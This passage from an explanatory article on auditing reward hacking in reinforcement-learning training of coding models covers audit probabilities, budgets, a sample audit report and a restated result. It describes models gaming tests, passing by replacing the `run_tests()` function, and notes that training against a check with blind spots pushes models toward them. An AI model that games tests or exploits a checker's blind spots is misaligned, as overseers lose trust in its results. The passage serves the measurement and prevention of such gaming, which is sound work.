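On average, this gives the fully audited advantage, with a variance of (1 − q)/q times the square of the change that an audit would make. An audit can overturn more results in groups with more passing answers, which probably explains why Sakib and colleagues put those groups first.

Suppose one group of 16 answers has two passes and a second group of 16 has 12, and half the passes in each are gamed. The second group contains six of the seven gamed answers, so an auditor who wants to count them learns more from that group. But each gamed answer has an advantage of 2.56 in the first group and only 0.56 in the second, so checking a pass in the first group addresses more than four times as much of the push toward gaming.

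The difference in goals may be only part of the explanation. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues also tried the group correction with audit probabilities chosen to reduce its variance. These probabilities, too, were higher for groups with fewer passes. In one run, this version recovered most of the lost accuracy and finished 1.2 points behind their own method. The best order for estimation may therefore depend on how gaming is distributed among the groups.

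Checks chosen to correct training can't measure the gaming rate, because the fewest-passes rule leaves some groups with no chance of an audit. A company that corrects training this way still needs a random audit of the finished model. That audit should preferably use a different strong check, because Li and colleagues warn that training against a check with blind spots would push the model toward those blind spots.

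### Limits of the training results

In both environments, about a quarter of answers were already gamed when the audits began. At the invented pool's rate of 0.05%, only 12% of 256-answer batches would contain any gamed answers. Most passing answers in low-pass groups would then probably be honest solutions to hard problems, and the rule would use nearly all its checks on them.

The method also needs a large enough budget. In the LeetCode environment, checking 20% of passing answers reduced gaming to 0.12% and 0.27% in two runs, but checking 10% left it at 40% and 45%. The 20% plan used roughly 800 to 870 strong checks over 40 steps, so 1,000 expert audits would barely cover one short training run of a small model.

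Li and colleagues tested only two environments and two small models. They assumed that the strong check makes no mistakes, and it used few enough resources that they could have checked everything. Experts are slower and sometimes wrong, and nobody has shown that the method works with them.

### What an audit report should contain

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a study of how researchers test software fixes, discusses what an evaluation should report so that others can check its claims. The table lists what a report on a gaming audit needs, with entries for the 600 and 400 plan that assume the random audits found no gaming.

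| Item | Entry for the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Pool | 1,000,000 logged outputs from one coding agent |
| Unit | One rollout |
| Selection rule | 600 at random from the whole pool, then 400 at random from the 10,000 flagged outputs |
| Audit probabilities | About 1 in 25 for flagged outputs and 1 in 1,667 for the others |
| Audits and hits | Random part: 600 audits, no hits. Flagged part: 400 audits, 16 hits |
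| Label checks | A second expert confirmed all 16 hits; nobody measured how much gaming the experts miss |
| Stopping rule | Fixed at 1,000 audits |
| Upper limit | 0.50%, one-sided, at 95% confidence, assuming the experts miss nothing |
| Power | If 0.05% of outputs are gamed, the random part has a 26% chance of at least one hit |

The report should give the selection rule and audit probabilities, because a reader might otherwise mistake the raw hit rate of 1.6% for the gaming rate. It should also give the statistical power, since a reader without it might take 600 audits that found no gaming as evidence that gaming is rarer than 0.05%. Finally, it should define gaming and state whether the model could have seen the tests used to detect it.

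Published results often leave readers to work most of this out. One of the three LeetCode runs that audited the fewest passes first appears in the paper with a gaming rate of 0.00% for the last ten steps. The paper's other details allow a fuller statement:

In the last 10 steps of a 40-step training run, Qwen3-4B wrote 2,560 answers, in 160 groups of 16 answers to the same problem. The strong check covered every answer and found no gaming, defined as passing only by replacing `run_tests()`. Three answers replaced the function, but two of them also solved the problem and the third failed. Nobody measured the strong check's error rate. If answers are independent, the upper limit on the gaming rate is 0.12% at 95% confidence, and the chance of detecting a rate of 0.05% was 72%. If gaming occurs only on certain problems, where the model games 30% of its answers, the upper limit is 0.56% and the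 chance of detecting the same 0.05% overall rate was 23%.

These limits describe the average over ten steps, during which the model kept changing. The last step alone had 256 answers, which give a limit of 1.2% even if they are independent. The run with no gamed answers was also the best of three, and the other two had two and four. Together, the three runs had six gamed answers in 7,680, or about 0.08%.
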